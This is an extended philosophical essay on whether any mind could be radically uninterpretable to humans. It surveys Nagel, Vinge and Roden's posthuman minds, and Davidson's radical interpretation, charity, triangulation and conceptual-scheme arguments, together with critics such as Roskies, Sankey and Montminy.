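# Could a Mind Be Radically Uninterpretable to Humans?

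## What would it mean for a mind to be beyond human understanding?

A radically uninterpretable mind is a hypothetical mind whose thoughts and desires no human could ever identify, however much time and evidence they had. Philosophers of mind and language discuss the idea mostly through imagined cases, such as extraterrestrials or humanity's distant technological descendants, and they disagree about whether such a mind could exist. Some think it is only modest to allow for the possibility, since humans are just one kind of thinker and may not be able to understand every other kind. Others think the idea proves incoherent when someone tries to spell it out. One such objection draws on the American philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, and another comes from David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University in Britain.

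Failing to understand a creature can mean being unable to predict what it will do, explain how it works inside, know what its experience is like, or say what it thinks and wants. These failures do not always go together, and only the last makes the creature's mind uninterpretable.

### Prediction, mechanism and experience

In everyday life, prediction and interpretation can each occur without the other. A chess novice cannot predict a grandmaster's next move, but knows that the grandmaster wants to win and that she believes her rook is under attack. An astronomer can predict an eclipse to the second without attributing thoughts to the moon.

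People understood one another's intentions long before anyone had heard of a neuron, so understanding a mind doesn't require knowing its mechanism. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls a problem that the philosopher David Lewis set in 1974, in which an investigator has every useful physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out from them what Karl believes, wants and means. Even a perfect account of how Karl works would still need to be interpreted. Chalmers finds the same gap in research on artificial intelligence. An engineer might discover that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active inside a system without knowing whether the system represents *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*.

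The best-known argument about the limits of human understanding concerns experience. In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Nagel (1974) held that a creature has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature. He assumed that bats have experience, but most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, a sense unlike any that humans have. A person can try to imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in the mouth at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic all day. Nagel pointed out that the person would then be imagining only what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat. They could not imagine what it is like for the bat, because they have only their own experience to draw on. Nagel thought he faced the same difficulty in understanding the experience of a person deaf and blind from birth.

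The bat is still interpretable. Nagel was willing to describe bats as feeling hunger and fear, and anyone who watches a bat swerve after a moth can say what it wants. On Nagel's view, one could also ascribe beliefs and aims to robots that behaved like people but experienced nothing, so ascribing beliefs to something does not require that it have experiences.

The two questions overlap in one place if Nagel was right that some of the character of human experience can be described only in terms that creatures like humans can understand. A Martian would not grasp those descriptions, and so would presumably miss the content of some human thoughts, namely those people have about how things feel to them. A kind of experience that outsiders cannot understand would then bring with it at least a few thoughts they cannot understand, though this falls far short of making the whole mind opaque.

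### Saying what a mind thinks and wants

Philosophers use *propositional attitude* to mean a mental state directed at something that a sentence can state, such as believing that it is hot outside, or wanting it to be hot outside. Chalmers includes degrees of belief, such as giving even odds that it is hot. The *content* of the state is what it is about and how it represents that thing as being. In all these examples, the content is that it is hot outside. People can take different attitudes to the same content. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, which another person might fear.

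*Interpretation* means assigning contents to a creature's states and utterances so that its behaviour makes sense. People do it all day without noticing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Jay, who would rather not meet Sally and has just learned that she is going to tonight's party. Anyone who knows this will suppose that Jay believes Sally will be there, and will predict that he will not go. If he stays home, the belief and the desire together explain why.

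Other pairs of beliefs and desires would also explain why Jay stayed at home. Perhaps he longs to see Sally, believes that she has cancelled, and has no other reason to go. An interpreter who sees only that he stayed at home cannot tell which pair is correct and has to look at what else he does and says. Beliefs and desires have to fit the behaviour together, which is one reason why interpreting a complete stranger is hard.

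Lewis asked for Karl's beliefs and desires to be expressed both in Karl's language and in the investigators' language. Among humans, it is usually easy to get from one to the other. Galileo might have said "La terra si muove", and an English speaker can report the same content by saying that he believed that the earth moves. A radically uninterpretable mind might have beliefs, and even sentences that express them, but no human could learn to understand those sentences or find others with the same content.

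These definitions rely on sentences, perhaps too heavily. A mouse seems to have something like a map of its surroundings, which can be right or wrong even though it isn't structured like a sentence. Chalmers proposes counting such states as propositional attitudes in a generalised sense. Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, goes further and imagines descendants of humanity who share a rich, wordless medium of thought and can no longer form attitudes with sentence-like contents at all. So an interpreter might fail to understand a creature for at least two reasons. Its thoughts might have contents that no human sentence captures, or its thinking might lack the kind of content that sentences capture.

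### Failure in practice and failure in principle

Interpreters often fail, and most of their failures reveal nothing about the minds they are trying to understand. Archaeologists at the palace of Knossos on Crete found thousands of clay tablets in Linear B, a script nobody could read, recording a language nobody could identify. In July 1952, more than fifty years after the first discovery, the architect Michael Ventris announced on BBC radio that the language was Greek. Judson's *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B* quotes Ventris's description of the tablets as palace records, including lists of shepherds and goldsmiths and counts of wheels sorted by material. Scholars are still unsure how to pronounce nearly a sixth of the signs.

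Some scripts have remained undeciphered for longer. Scholars have worked for over a century on the inscriptions of the Indus civilisation, which flourished some 4,000 years ago in what is now Pakistan and north-west India. A claimed decipherment in a new preprint has caused controversy among researchers, according to National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026). Linear A, the script of Minoan Crete, is also undeciphered. Mint's *Cracking the code* explains that every successful decipherment has had an anchor, usually a bilingual text or a known related language, and that Linear A has neither. In June 2026 an amateur linguist claimed to have shown that its language was Semitic, but Mint described the claim as still under review.

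Suppose no bilingual tablet ever turns up and nobody ever reads Linear A. The failure would be permanent, but it would still be a failure in practice, because the only obstacle is missing evidence. The Minoans were human, so a traveller who settled among them could have learned their language in the ordinary way.

Nagel drew the same line with an example from mathematics. If the Black Death had killed everyone before Georg Cantor discovered transfinite numbers (which measure the sizes of infinite collections), there would still have been facts about those numbers, but no human would ever have grasped them. Humans were capable of grasping them and would have run out of time. But Nagel thought one might also believe in facts that are beyond human understanding in principle, which humans could not represent "even if the species lasted for ever" because the structure of the human mind does not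 permit concepts of the right type.

A mind is radically uninterpretable only if humans could not understand it even with more time, better evidence and patient teaching. It is not obvious how anybody could establish that a given creature met this condition, because a mind that nobody can interpret would look much the same from outside as one that nobody has interpreted yet. Calling a mind uninterpretable "in principle" also leaves open what help the interpreter may have. Extra centuries and a bilingual dictionary are plainly allowed, but it is much less clear whether a brain implant or a redesigned brain would be.

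### Vinge's claim and Roden's reply

The question about posthuman minds goes back to the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) predicted that within thirty years humans would have the means to create intelligence greater than their own, which might then create intelligence greater still. Vinge called this event the Singularity, a point at which "our models must be discarded". In an earlier version, published in Omni magazine in January 1983, he wrote that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding" (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, *Singularity*).

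Vinge was writing largely about prediction. Science-fiction writers like him, who tried to extrapolate from present technology, found that they could see only so far ahead. But he also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" meant a mind like a human one that ran much faster, while "strong superhumanity" meant a different kind of mind. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech allows and to copy and merge pieces of themselves. He thought the era they brought in would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil".

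A merely fast mind would think too quickly for any human to keep up with, but a person could still follow its thoughts one by one in a slowed-down transcript. Only a strongly superhuman mind might be impossible to understand even in principle. The dog analogy illustrates how one kind of mind might be shut out of another's thoughts, but it gives no independent reason to think that humans will ever be in the dog's position. Vinge did not go as far as predicting total incomprehension. He thought that some notions of ethics would apply even after the Singularity, and that knowledge, memory and thought need never disappear.

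Roden uses "posthuman" for a technological descendant of humanity that has come to act independently of human society. On his reading of Vinge's scenario, posthumans might be so much cleverer than humans that humans could neither understand their thoughts nor foresee the effects of their technology. They might also have experiences so alien that nobody could judge whether their lives were worth living. Roden argues that people have a duty to weigh what their technology may bring about, but cannot fulfil it if the results are beings they are unable to understand. He calls this practical problem the "posthuman impasse".

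Roden avoided this problem by rejecting the strongest version of the claim. He conceded that posthumans might be so powerful, or think in so strange a format, that unaltered humans would fail to interpret them. But posthumans are not uninterpretable in principle just because success is not guaranteed. He used the term "radical alien" for a being that no human could interpret even in principle, and concluded that there are no grounds for expecting posthumans to be radical aliens.

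### Two objections

In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, an abstract that preceded the essay, Roden distinguished two reasons for doubting that any mind could be closed to humans in this way.

The objection from interpretation draws on Davidson, and Dennett's work supports a version of it. On this view, to have thoughts is to behave in ways that an interpreter could make sense of by assigning beliefs and desires. If no assignment would make sense of a creature's behaviour, the creature would have no thoughts, so a mind that nobody could interpret cannot exist.

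Roden himself raises the objection from essence. Anyone who calls a mind uninterpretable to humans in principle treats the inability to understand it as essential to being human. Roden denies that a being must have any particular set of traits, including inabilities, to be human. If he is right, humans have no fixed set of abilities, and no definite class of things is beyond them in principle.

The objection from interpretation concerns what it takes to be a mind, whoever the interpreter is, while the objection from essence concerns the humans who supposedly could not understand certain minds. A philosopher could accept the objection from essence and still hold that a creature may have thoughts even if no one can interpret them.

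## Does having thoughts depend on being interpretable?

Most people would suppose that a creature has its thoughts whether or not anyone can work out what they are. The objection from interpretation rests on Davidson's contrary view, which philosophers call *interpretationism*. Roskies (2015) explains in *Davidson on Believers* that interpretationists give a single answer to three questions: why a creature has propositional attitudes at all, which ones it has, and when anyone is justified in attributing them. All three depend on which interpretation makes the best sense of the creature's behaviour.

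Davidson asked how one person could come to understand another with no help at all. His answer is fairly persuasive, and one can accept it without accepting what he concluded from it about minds.

### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

Davidson adapted a thought experiment by the American philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who has no dictionary or bilingual guide and is living among people whose language is unrelated to any the linguist knows. The linguist's only evidence is what the people say and do and what is happening around them. If they say "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, and agree when the linguist says it as another rabbit appears, the linguist can tentatively write down "rabbit". Quine called this *radical translation*, because the linguist aims to write a manual that pairs the foreign sentences with familiar ones.

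Davidson wanted more than a translation manual, because someone could know that the German "Es regnet" translates the French "Il pleut" without understanding either sentence. *Radical interpretation* therefore asks what an interpreter could know that would let them understand a speaker, and how they could find it out without already knowing what the speaker means or believes. Davidson's answer, as Gross summarises it in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, was a theory of truth for the speaker's language, which the interpreter tests against which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances.

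The theory of truth is there because people understand any number of sentences they have never met before, although they have learned only finitely many words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes how he inferred that a language must have a recursive structure, in which speakers form new sentences by applying a limited set of operations again and again. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski had already shown, for formal languages, how a finite list of axioms about words and their combinations can entail a statement of the conditions under which each sentence is true. For one German sentence, the statement would be:

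> "Es regnet" is true when a speaker utters it if and only if it is raining near that speaker at that time.

This is informative to anyone who doesn't know German, though it looks trivial to anyone who does. Davidson thought that a person who could derive such a statement for every German sentence would be able to understand German. Tarski had taken translation for granted to define truth, and Davidson reversed this by taking truth for granted and using it to explain meaning.

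The interpreter has to start from evidence they can collect before they understand a word, such as the fact that a speaker holds a sentence true. A visitor who speaks no Hungarian can often see that everyone at a meeting agrees with the last remark without knowing what it meant. Davidson calls such attitudes "non-individuative" (quoted in Hutto and Satne 2017, *Demystifying Davidson*), meaning that an interpreter can detect them without assigning them any particular content.

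### Kurt and the rain

In his essay "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson gives the example of a man called Kurt who says "Es regnet". According to a summary on The Philosophy Forum, *Davidson: Radical Interpretation*, Davidson asks what evidence would support the theory that Kurt said that it is raining.

Suppose the interpreter sees Kurt standing in the rain at noon on Saturday and can tell that he holds "Es regnet" true. He holds it true because of what he takes it to mean and what he believes. If it means that it is raining, he believes that it is raining. If it means that the sky is clear, he believes that the sky is clear and is badly mistaken. If it means that Berlin is in Germany, he has a true belief that has nothing to do with the weather. Each of these pairs of meaning and belief fits what the interpreter saw, so the interpreter cannot work out the meaning without knowing the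 belief, or the belief without knowing the meaning.

With more observation, the interpreter sees that Kurt stops holding the sentence true when the rain stops, even though Berlin is still in Germany, so the sentence is unlikely to mean that Berlin is in Germany. But no amount of observation rules out that it means the sky is clear, if the interpreter is willing to suppose that Kurt is always wrong about the weather. To get further, the interpreter has to fix one of the unknowns. Davidson proposed assuming that Kurt is mostly right about what is plainly in front of him. On that assumption, Kurt believes that it is raining when rain is falling on him. Since Kurt and his neighbours hold "Es regnet" true when it is raining near them and not otherwise, the interpreter adopts the statement of truth conditions given above.

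Once the interpreter has assigned a meaning to a sentence, they can use it to identify particular beliefs, including false ones. Suppose Kurt wakes one dry morning to the sound of a garden sprinkler hitting the window and says "Es regnet". The interpreter could decide that the sentence means "I can hear water", but that would not fit all the times Kurt has said it in silent drizzle. It is simpler to conclude that Kurt falsely believes it is raining.

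The interpreter works out other sentences in the same way. Kurt rejects "Es regnet nicht" whenever he accepts "Es regnet", which suggests that "nicht" expresses negation. He accepts "Es regnet und es ist kalt" only when he accepts both halves, so "und" probably means "and". The interpreter can then use these words to help interpret sentences about things nobody can point to, such as last year's harvest, and check those interpretations against everything else Kurt says.

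A statement of a sentence's truth conditions can be correct without giving the sentence's meaning. "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining and two plus two is four, but the sentence is not about arithmetic. Davidson hoped to exclude such statements by requiring the axioms for each word to work in every sentence where the word occurs. He accepted that more than one theory of a language might still fit all the evidence. This does not support the claim that a mind could be radically uninterpretable, because a mind with several equally good interpretations is still interpretable.

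### The principle of charity

The interpreter could not have started without assuming the *principle of charity*. Hutto and Satne divide it into two assumptions, that the speaker is trying to make assertions about features of the world and that those assertions are mostly competent and correct. The speaker's beliefs must also be largely consistent with one another.

Charity leaves room for mistakes. Davidson wrote that "error is what gives belief its point". But the interpreter can find Kurt wrong about the sprinkler only because they have so often found him right about rain. Davidson handled irrationality similarly. Marcia Cavell, his widow, explains in her introduction to his *Problems of Rationality* (2004) that he thought the mind contained several partly independent structures of belief and desire. Somebody can deceive themselves by keeping two contradictory beliefs apart, while most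 of what they think is still coherent.

Davidson thought that an interpreter who finds no coherent pattern at all should stop supposing they are dealing with a thinker. This turns a rule for interpreters into a claim about minds, and it isn't obvious that the inference is justified. Perhaps an interpreter has to assume that a speaker is mostly right, but that assumption could still be false.

Davidson's readers disagree about how strong the principle of charity is. Hutto and Satne contrast Christian Barth, who takes charity to be a condition on the very possibility of thinking about an objective world, with Robert Sinclair, who takes it to be necessary "for creatures like ourselves", with a particular evolutionary history and particular senses. Sinclair's reading makes Davidson's view easier to believe, but it weakens the case against the possibility of radically uninterpretable minds, because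 humans might be able to interpret only creatures that resemble them in certain ways, and some thinkers might not resemble them in those ways.

Davidson said he had never confused the empirical question of how people understand one another with the philosophical question of what is necessary and sufficient for understanding. But a condition on understanding thoughts is not automatically a condition on having them, so he needed further reasons to connect the two.

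### Beliefs come in networks

Davidson was a *holist* about belief, meaning he thought the content of any belief depends on many others. In Hutto and Satne's example, the thought that Australia is teeming with dangerous flora and fauna has that content partly because the thinker also believes that Australia is a country, that it is south of Indonesia and that the box jellyfish is a dangerous animal. Without enough beliefs like these, it would no longer be clear that the person was thinking about Australia.

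Davidson argued that only speech shows such connections in enough detail. He borrowed a case from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat up a tree and stands barking at the trunk. We would naturally say that the dog believes the cat is up the tree. But if the tree is a maple, nothing in the dog's behaviour seems to settle whether it believes the cat is up the maple, or whether it thinks of the cat as a cat, as an animal, or just as something to chase. Davidson concluded that we have no justification for attributing any of these beliefs to the dog.

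Roskies thinks this is a bad argument. Even if all propositional attitudes and sentences have definite contents, it does not follow that only a creature with language could have attitudes with definite contents. She also doubts that all human beliefs are so definite. Hutto and Satne quote Peter Carruthers, who conceded that people have to describe animal thoughts in adult human concepts but called this "our problem, not theirs". Barth defends a version of Davidson's view but agrees that the example shows at most when people may attribute thoughts to a creature, not when it has them.

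Holism still gives Davidson some support. If beliefs come only in networks, a believer should behave in complex, connected ways, and a stone cannot have a single secret belief about the weather. But the network might be small, and it might show in action instead of speech. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley argues that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they have reasons for acting in one kind of situation that they cannot carry over to others. She thinks even these limited reasons are connected enough, and leave enough room for error, to count as the animal's own.

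### Does a believer need the concept of belief?

Davidson had a more ambitious argument, which he developed in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). *Rational Animals* begins with him declining to decide whether dolphins, apes, human embryos or politicians are rational. He wanted to know what makes anything rational, and suggested that the test was whether it had propositional attitudes. Roskies reconstructs what she calls his "Master Argument" like this:

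1. Anything that has propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anything that has the concept of belief has a language.
4. So anything that has propositional attitudes has a language.

Davidson used "having a language" to mean being able to speak and to understand other speakers. If his argument works, every thinker belongs to some group whose members can interpret it, which rules out a thinker that nobody could interpret.

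Davidson supported the second step by appealing to surprise. In an example that the blog *Notes from the Wired* recounts, a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, then finds that there isn't. Davidson held that to be surprised, the man must notice that his belief was false, not just that his pocket is empty. For that he needs the idea of a belief as something that can be false. Davidson thought that we understand this idea through its role in interpreting speech. For example, an interpreter uses it when deciding that Kurt mistook a sprinkler for rain.

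Roskies replies that "the concept of belief" could mean several things, and that the argument fails on each of them. It could mean a full understanding that other people may represent the world wrongly. Psychologists usually test for this by asking a child where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. On the standard account, children pass only at about four. But two-year-olds and three-year-olds already say things like "I want the green monkey!" and "I think the ball is under the bed". They plainly have desires and beliefs, so the second step is false. Some psychologists think children understand false beliefs much earlier. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported signs of this understanding in fifteen-month-old infants, who have hardly any language. If infants that young do understand false beliefs, the third step is false.

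Davidson's remarks about surprise suggest that he may have meant only a grasp of the difference between how things are and how one takes them to be. Roskies answers with an experiment that Karen Wynn published in 1992. Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, hid it behind a screen, and then added a second toy as they watched. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Roskies takes this as surprise at a mismatch between the world and the infant's representation of it, more than a year before language develops. Researchers have obtained similar results with monkeys, which never develop language.

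An intermediate reading requires a believer to be able to attribute mental states to others. Roskies cites a 2000 study by Brian Hare and colleagues, in which subordinate animals approached food when a dominant male could not see it. (She calls them rhesus monkeys, but they are chimpanzees according to the study's title.) She admits that the evidence is weaker for this reading, and that nobody has convincingly shown that animals attribute beliefs as such. But she sees no reason why a creature should need to attribute beliefs in order to have them. She thinks the Master Argument seems convincing only because readers take the concept of belief in a weak sense at the second step and a strong sense at the third.

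### What Davidson can say about the animals

The infant studies are not decisive against Davidson. Looking longer at an unexpected scene is some evidence of surprise, but Davidson used the word to mean awareness that one had been wrong. Roskies suggests that an infant need only compare an image of the hidden toys with what it now sees, and trust its eyes over the image. A simple alarm makes a similar comparison between a stored picture and a camera feed, and few people would say that it grasps the difference between appearance and reality. Roskies acknowledges that Onishi and Baillargeon's results might reflect something short of full belief, in which case they would not refute the third step.

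The example of the talking three-year-old is harder for Davidson to answer. He could say that such children have enough of the concept of belief to count as having thoughts, but then he has to explain how much is enough in a way that still excludes apes. Roskies also argues, without relying on experiments, that it seems a creature must be able to believe things before it can have beliefs about its beliefs, so believing looks more basic than having the concept of belief.

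Roskies also makes a positive case for animal thought. Animals forage nearly optimally, and explaining their behaviour by beliefs and desires works well. If Davidson would attribute beliefs to a silent person because of how the person behaves, it seems arbitrary not to do the same for an ape. In *Notes from the Wired*'s summary, Davidson replied that having no better explanation of an animal's behaviour does not make this one true. That is fair in general, but odd coming from an interpretationist, who holds that the best interpretation of a human is the true one.

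In *Crediting Animals with the Ability to Think*, a commentary on Roskies, Pompe-Alama adds that words often count for less than actions, even among humans. She imagines a neighbour who says he is saving for a summer holiday and then walks into the casino where he usually loses his money. Most people would judge his intentions by what he did rather than what he said. She suspects that philosophers overrate language because thinking feels to them like talking silently to themselves, and she recommends studying the brain mechanisms that produce thoughts.

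Roskies agreed with much of this, but she thought Davidson's view came from his theory of interpretation and did not depend on what thinking feels like. She also doubted that brain scans would settle the matter. Activity in the language areas during thought might be only a side effect of thinking, and if a scan showed no activity there, the scanner might have missed it.

### Triangulation

Davidson had another argument for connecting thought with communication, based on how thoughts come to be about anything. When Kurt says "Es regnet" ("It's raining"), a chain of causes runs from the clouds through the falling drops to his skin and nerves. Something has to determine that his remark is about the rain and not about the state of his nerves. Davidson answered that a second creature must be responding both to the same thing and to Kurt's response. The two chains of causes meet at the rain, much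 as a surveyor locates a distant tower where two lines of sight cross. Davidson called this *triangulation*. The second creature also makes the idea of error possible, because each can find the other responding differently to the same thing.

Davidson used the same idea against the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed counting a computer as thinking if a questioner could not tell its answers from a person's. According to Cavell, Davidson objected that the questioner would learn only that the computer's sentences were well formed. To know whether the computer meant anything by them, the questioner would have to see what in their shared world caused its responses. The computer would also need a history of dealing with objects and with others. So in Davidson's view, a creature could seem easy to interpret in conversation and still have no thoughts.

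Roskies makes two objections to triangulation. The first is that it does not require language, because two creatures could attend to the same object, and to each other, without speaking. The second is that it cannot be the source of the idea of an external world, because Kurt must already take the other person to be part of that world before the two of them can compare responses.

Montminy, in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, argues that Davidson has at best shown that a thinker must be able to triangulate, not that it must ever have done so. He also denies that triangulation makes thoughts refer to distant objects rather than to patterns of stimulation closer to the thinker. This seems right, since two people in the rain share similar sensations as well as the rain itself.

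If Montminy is right, a creature that had spent its whole life alone could have thoughts. This would be a serious problem for Davidson, but not for the objection to radically uninterpretable minds. That objection requires only that somebody *could* interpret the solitary creature, and others could presumably interpret a creature capable of triangulating if they met it.

### Minds without content

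Davidson's view makes the origin of thought puzzling. Infants become speakers, and humans had ancestors without language, so on his view thinking must have begun at some point. Davidson admitted that he could not describe the stages in between. He wrote that we have words for mindless nature and for beliefs and intentions, but no vocabulary for anything intermediate. Hutto and Satne quote John McDowell's complaint that this "smacks of magic".

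Hutto and Satne's own solution is to separate directedness from content, which philosophers usually treat as one thing. They argue that a mind can be directed at something in the world without representing it as being one way or another. On this view, Malcolm's dog is directed at the cat and the tree, but its attitude has no content, so it is a mistake to ask whether the dog thinks of the cat as a cat or as something to chase. This is the central idea of *radical enactivism*, which holds that the most basic minds engage with the world without content. Such engagement allows infants and adults to attend to the same things, and so to begin the shared practices through which, in their view, contentful thought arises.

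Davidson could accept much of this. He told one of them in 1991 that whether animals have beliefs was of no importance in itself, since "one can use words as one pleases", but that anyone who talked about thought before language had to say precisely what they meant. Hutto and Satne try to do that. It is less clear whether they succeed, because the old question about the dog may still apply. One can ask what makes the dog directed at the cat, and not at the movement or the smell. Hutto and Satne look to biology for the answer, arguing that evolution has shaped what animals respond to.

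If this proposal works, a creature could have a mind without having thoughts that anyone could put into words. An interpreter would find no such thoughts because the creature would have none, not because they were hidden. The creature need not be baffling, since people get along well enough with dogs.

### "We could not tell" and "there is nothing to tell"

In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983), Davidson wrote that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meaning "is all there is to learn", and that the same is true of the speaker's beliefs. The web essay *Davidson's Philosophy of Language of the Field Linguist* presents this claim as the basis of his whole method.

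Davidson's view looks to his critics like *verificationism*, the doctrine that a claim means something only if there is some way to check it. Few philosophers now accept this in general. There are surely facts about the distant past that nobody could ever check. Roskies suspects that Davidson confused whether a creature has attitudes with what evidence would show that it does. Pompe-Alama raises a similar doubt about animals, asking whether humans' inability to grasp how animals represent the world shows that they really represent it differently. Couto (2022) defends Davidson by reading him as showing only that nobody could ever confirm that a creature without language thinks, which leaves open whether it does.

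The argument from Malcolm's dog does seem to make this mistake. It starts from the difficulty of choosing between descriptions of the dog's thought, and it shows that the dog has no thoughts only if any thought the dog had would show in its behavior. The arguments from the concept of belief and from triangulation instead concern what a creature needs in order to think, and they would apply even if everyone had perfect evidence. If they fail, they fail for the reasons Roskies and Montminy give.

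Davidson can also deny that his claim about the fully informed interpreter is verificationist. The blog *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics* notes that the 1983 essay carefully separates questions of meaning from questions of justification. His claim is also about an interpreter who has missed nothing relevant in what the speaker says and does or in the circumstances, not about the evidence that any actual interpreter has. If Kurt's words had a further meaning that made no difference to any of this, no German child could have learned it and no German adult could be using it to communicate. This is a good reason, independent of any general doctrine about evidence, to think that the meanings of words in a public language can be discovered.

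Beliefs are different, because Kurt can have them without anyone learning them. Davidson's best answer is probably one that Cavell gives when discussing how he compared different people's values. She writes that we could complain that an interpretation is merely the interpreter's own view only if we had some other concept of what beliefs and desires are "really" like, and we do not. Davidson compared attributing attitudes to measuring length, which also makes sense only within a framework. But a plank has a length even if nobody could ever get near enough to measure it, and Kurt might likewise have beliefs that nobody could ever interpret.

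Some philosophers also think they do have another concept of belief. Jerry Fodor took beliefs to involve sentences in an inner language, which a creature could have without speaking any outer one. Roskies points out that Davidson himself took beliefs to be real states with a physical basis. If so, it is hard to see why behaviour should be the only guide to them. In *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Ellis sees a bias in Davidson's work because his views about the mind consistently come from his reflections on language and interpretation. Someone who began with brains or animals might never have concluded that interpretability was essential to thought.

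If Davidson's claim about the fully informed interpreter is true, every thought could be interpreted by some possible interpreter, but not necessarily by a human. To conclude that humans could interpret every thought, one would also have to show that a human could be that fully informed interpreter, or that anything with thoughts must have a language that humans could translate.

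## Could there be a language that no human could translate?

One way to close this gap would be to show that nothing can be a language unless humans could translate it. Davidson argued for something close to this in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Combined with his claim that every thinker has a language, this would mean that humans could interpret every thought.

Davidson was arguing against the idea that people can have different *conceptual schemes*, or ways of sorting and describing the world, so that some people's beliefs have no counterpart in the minds of others. The American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that Hopi and English contain such different pictures of the world that nobody could "calibrate" one with the other. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists on either side of a scientific revolution "live in different worlds". Davidson pointed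 out that Whorf used English to say what his sample Hopi sentences meant, and that Kuhn described the old science very well in modern terms. If they could do that, the differences were not as deep as they claimed.

### The argument in steps

Davidson considered a shortcut. Any evidence that we could not interpret some activity as speech would also be evidence that it was not speech. He thought this was true, but he did not want to win simply by declaring that languages must be translatable. The longer argument goes roughly like this:

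1. People who speak different languages share a conceptual scheme if they could translate each other's languages. So we can treat a conceptual scheme as a set of intertranslatable languages.
2. A scheme wholly unlike ours would belong to speakers of a language in which we could translate no significant range of sentences.
3. To make sense of such a language, we must be able to say what makes it a language without mentioning translation.
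4. The usual proposals are that a language *organises* reality or experience, or that it *fits* reality or experience.
5. We can tell that a language organises things differently from ours only if we can translate most of it.
6. To fit all the possible evidence is simply to be true, so a wholly alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".
7. We do not understand truth, as applied to language, independently of translation.
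8. So we can make no sense of a language that we could not translate at all.
9. If we can translate only part of a language, no evidence can force us to say that its speakers differ from us in their concepts and not just in their beliefs.
10. So we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from our own.

Davidson says in a parenthesis that he will ignore asymmetries, presumably meaning cases where translation works in only one direction. This omission matters more than it seems, because if there are minds far superior to ours, they might translate everything we say while we could translate very little of what they say.

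### Organising and fitting

Davidson argued that a language can organise the world only if the world already contains things to sort, just as organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it. Someone told to organise the closet itself, and not the things in it, would be bewildered, he said. We can describe an unfamiliar way of sorting things only if we can pick out the same things ourselves. If a language has one word for both blue and green, an English speaker can say exactly how it differs from English, because both languages have words for the same leaves and skies. Davidson thought the same argument applied to the idea that languages organise experience. If experience consists of events such as stubbing a toe or hearing an oboe, a language that organises them must be very like ours.

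*In defence of untranslatability* (Sankey, 1990) replies that this assumes what Davidson needed to prove. We may have to understand a language to find out that it sorts things differently, but Davidson assumes that we could understand it only by translating it. Sankey also distinguishes what makes something a language from how anyone could tell that it is one. A language might organise the world in a way that no human could detect. He therefore accuses Davidson of verificationism, and here the charge seems fair.

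Fitting applies to whole sentences, which people use to make predictions and then compare with the evidence. Davidson meant all possible sensory evidence, and he thought a theory that fitted all of it would be true. Sankey disagrees, because a theory could get every observation right and still be wrong about things nobody can observe. He adds that the theories people have called untranslatable were often false. For example, chemists once believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and they spoke of "dephlogisticated air". They sometimes used this term to refer to oxygen, but Sankey holds that no expression in the oxygen theory means the same thing.

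Goldberg (2012) points out in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth* that organising and fitting may not be the only options. People also use language to teach, to make appointments and to tell lies. If creatures exchanged long sequences of sounds and then regularly turned up at the same distant place, an observer who couldn't translate a word would still have some reason to think they had arranged to meet.

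### Truth without translation

Davidson's claim about truth relies on *Convention T*, Tarski's test for a theory of truth. It requires a statement like the one about "Es regnet" for every sentence in the language. If the theory is written in English, the second half of each statement must translate the sentence into English. Suppose the inhabitants of Pluto have a sentence, "Glorp", that has no English translation. An English speaker can write "'Glorp' is true in Plutonian if and only if" but cannot finish the statement. Davidson thought Convention T embodied our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth, so he saw little hope of making sense of a sentence that was true but untranslatable.

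This fits awkwardly with Davidson's own theory of interpretation, which reversed Tarski's procedure by starting from truth. An interpreter who relies on the idea of truth before translating anything can hardly need a translation to have that idea. Davidson could reply, as he argued elsewhere, that nobody acquires the idea of truth without communicating with somebody. But that would tie truth to communication in some language or other, and the Plutonians also communicate in a language.

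Sankey makes the same point with an imaginary linguist who has learned Alien, a language that does not translate into English. The linguist notices that speakers attach a word, "T", to the names of sentences, and that they are willing to call a sentence T exactly when they are willing to assert the sentence itself. "True" works the same way in English, so the linguist has good reason to think that "T" is the Alien word for "true". Sankey concludes that there is a general concept of truth, which "true" expresses in English and "T" expresses in Alien.

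He also finds a problem with Davidson's concession that translation can fail locally. Suppose Plutonian translates well into English except for the sentence "Glorp", and English speakers later coin a word that lets them translate it. If "Glorp" is true after they coin the word, it was surely true the day before. So a sentence can be true while English has no translation for it, and it is hard to see why this should be possible for one sentence but not for a thousand.

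### Ketches and yawls

Davidson begins his treatment of partial failure with an example in which you see a ketch sailing by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in the position of the smaller one. Your companion may have misjudged the mast's position and so have a false belief about the boat. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch.

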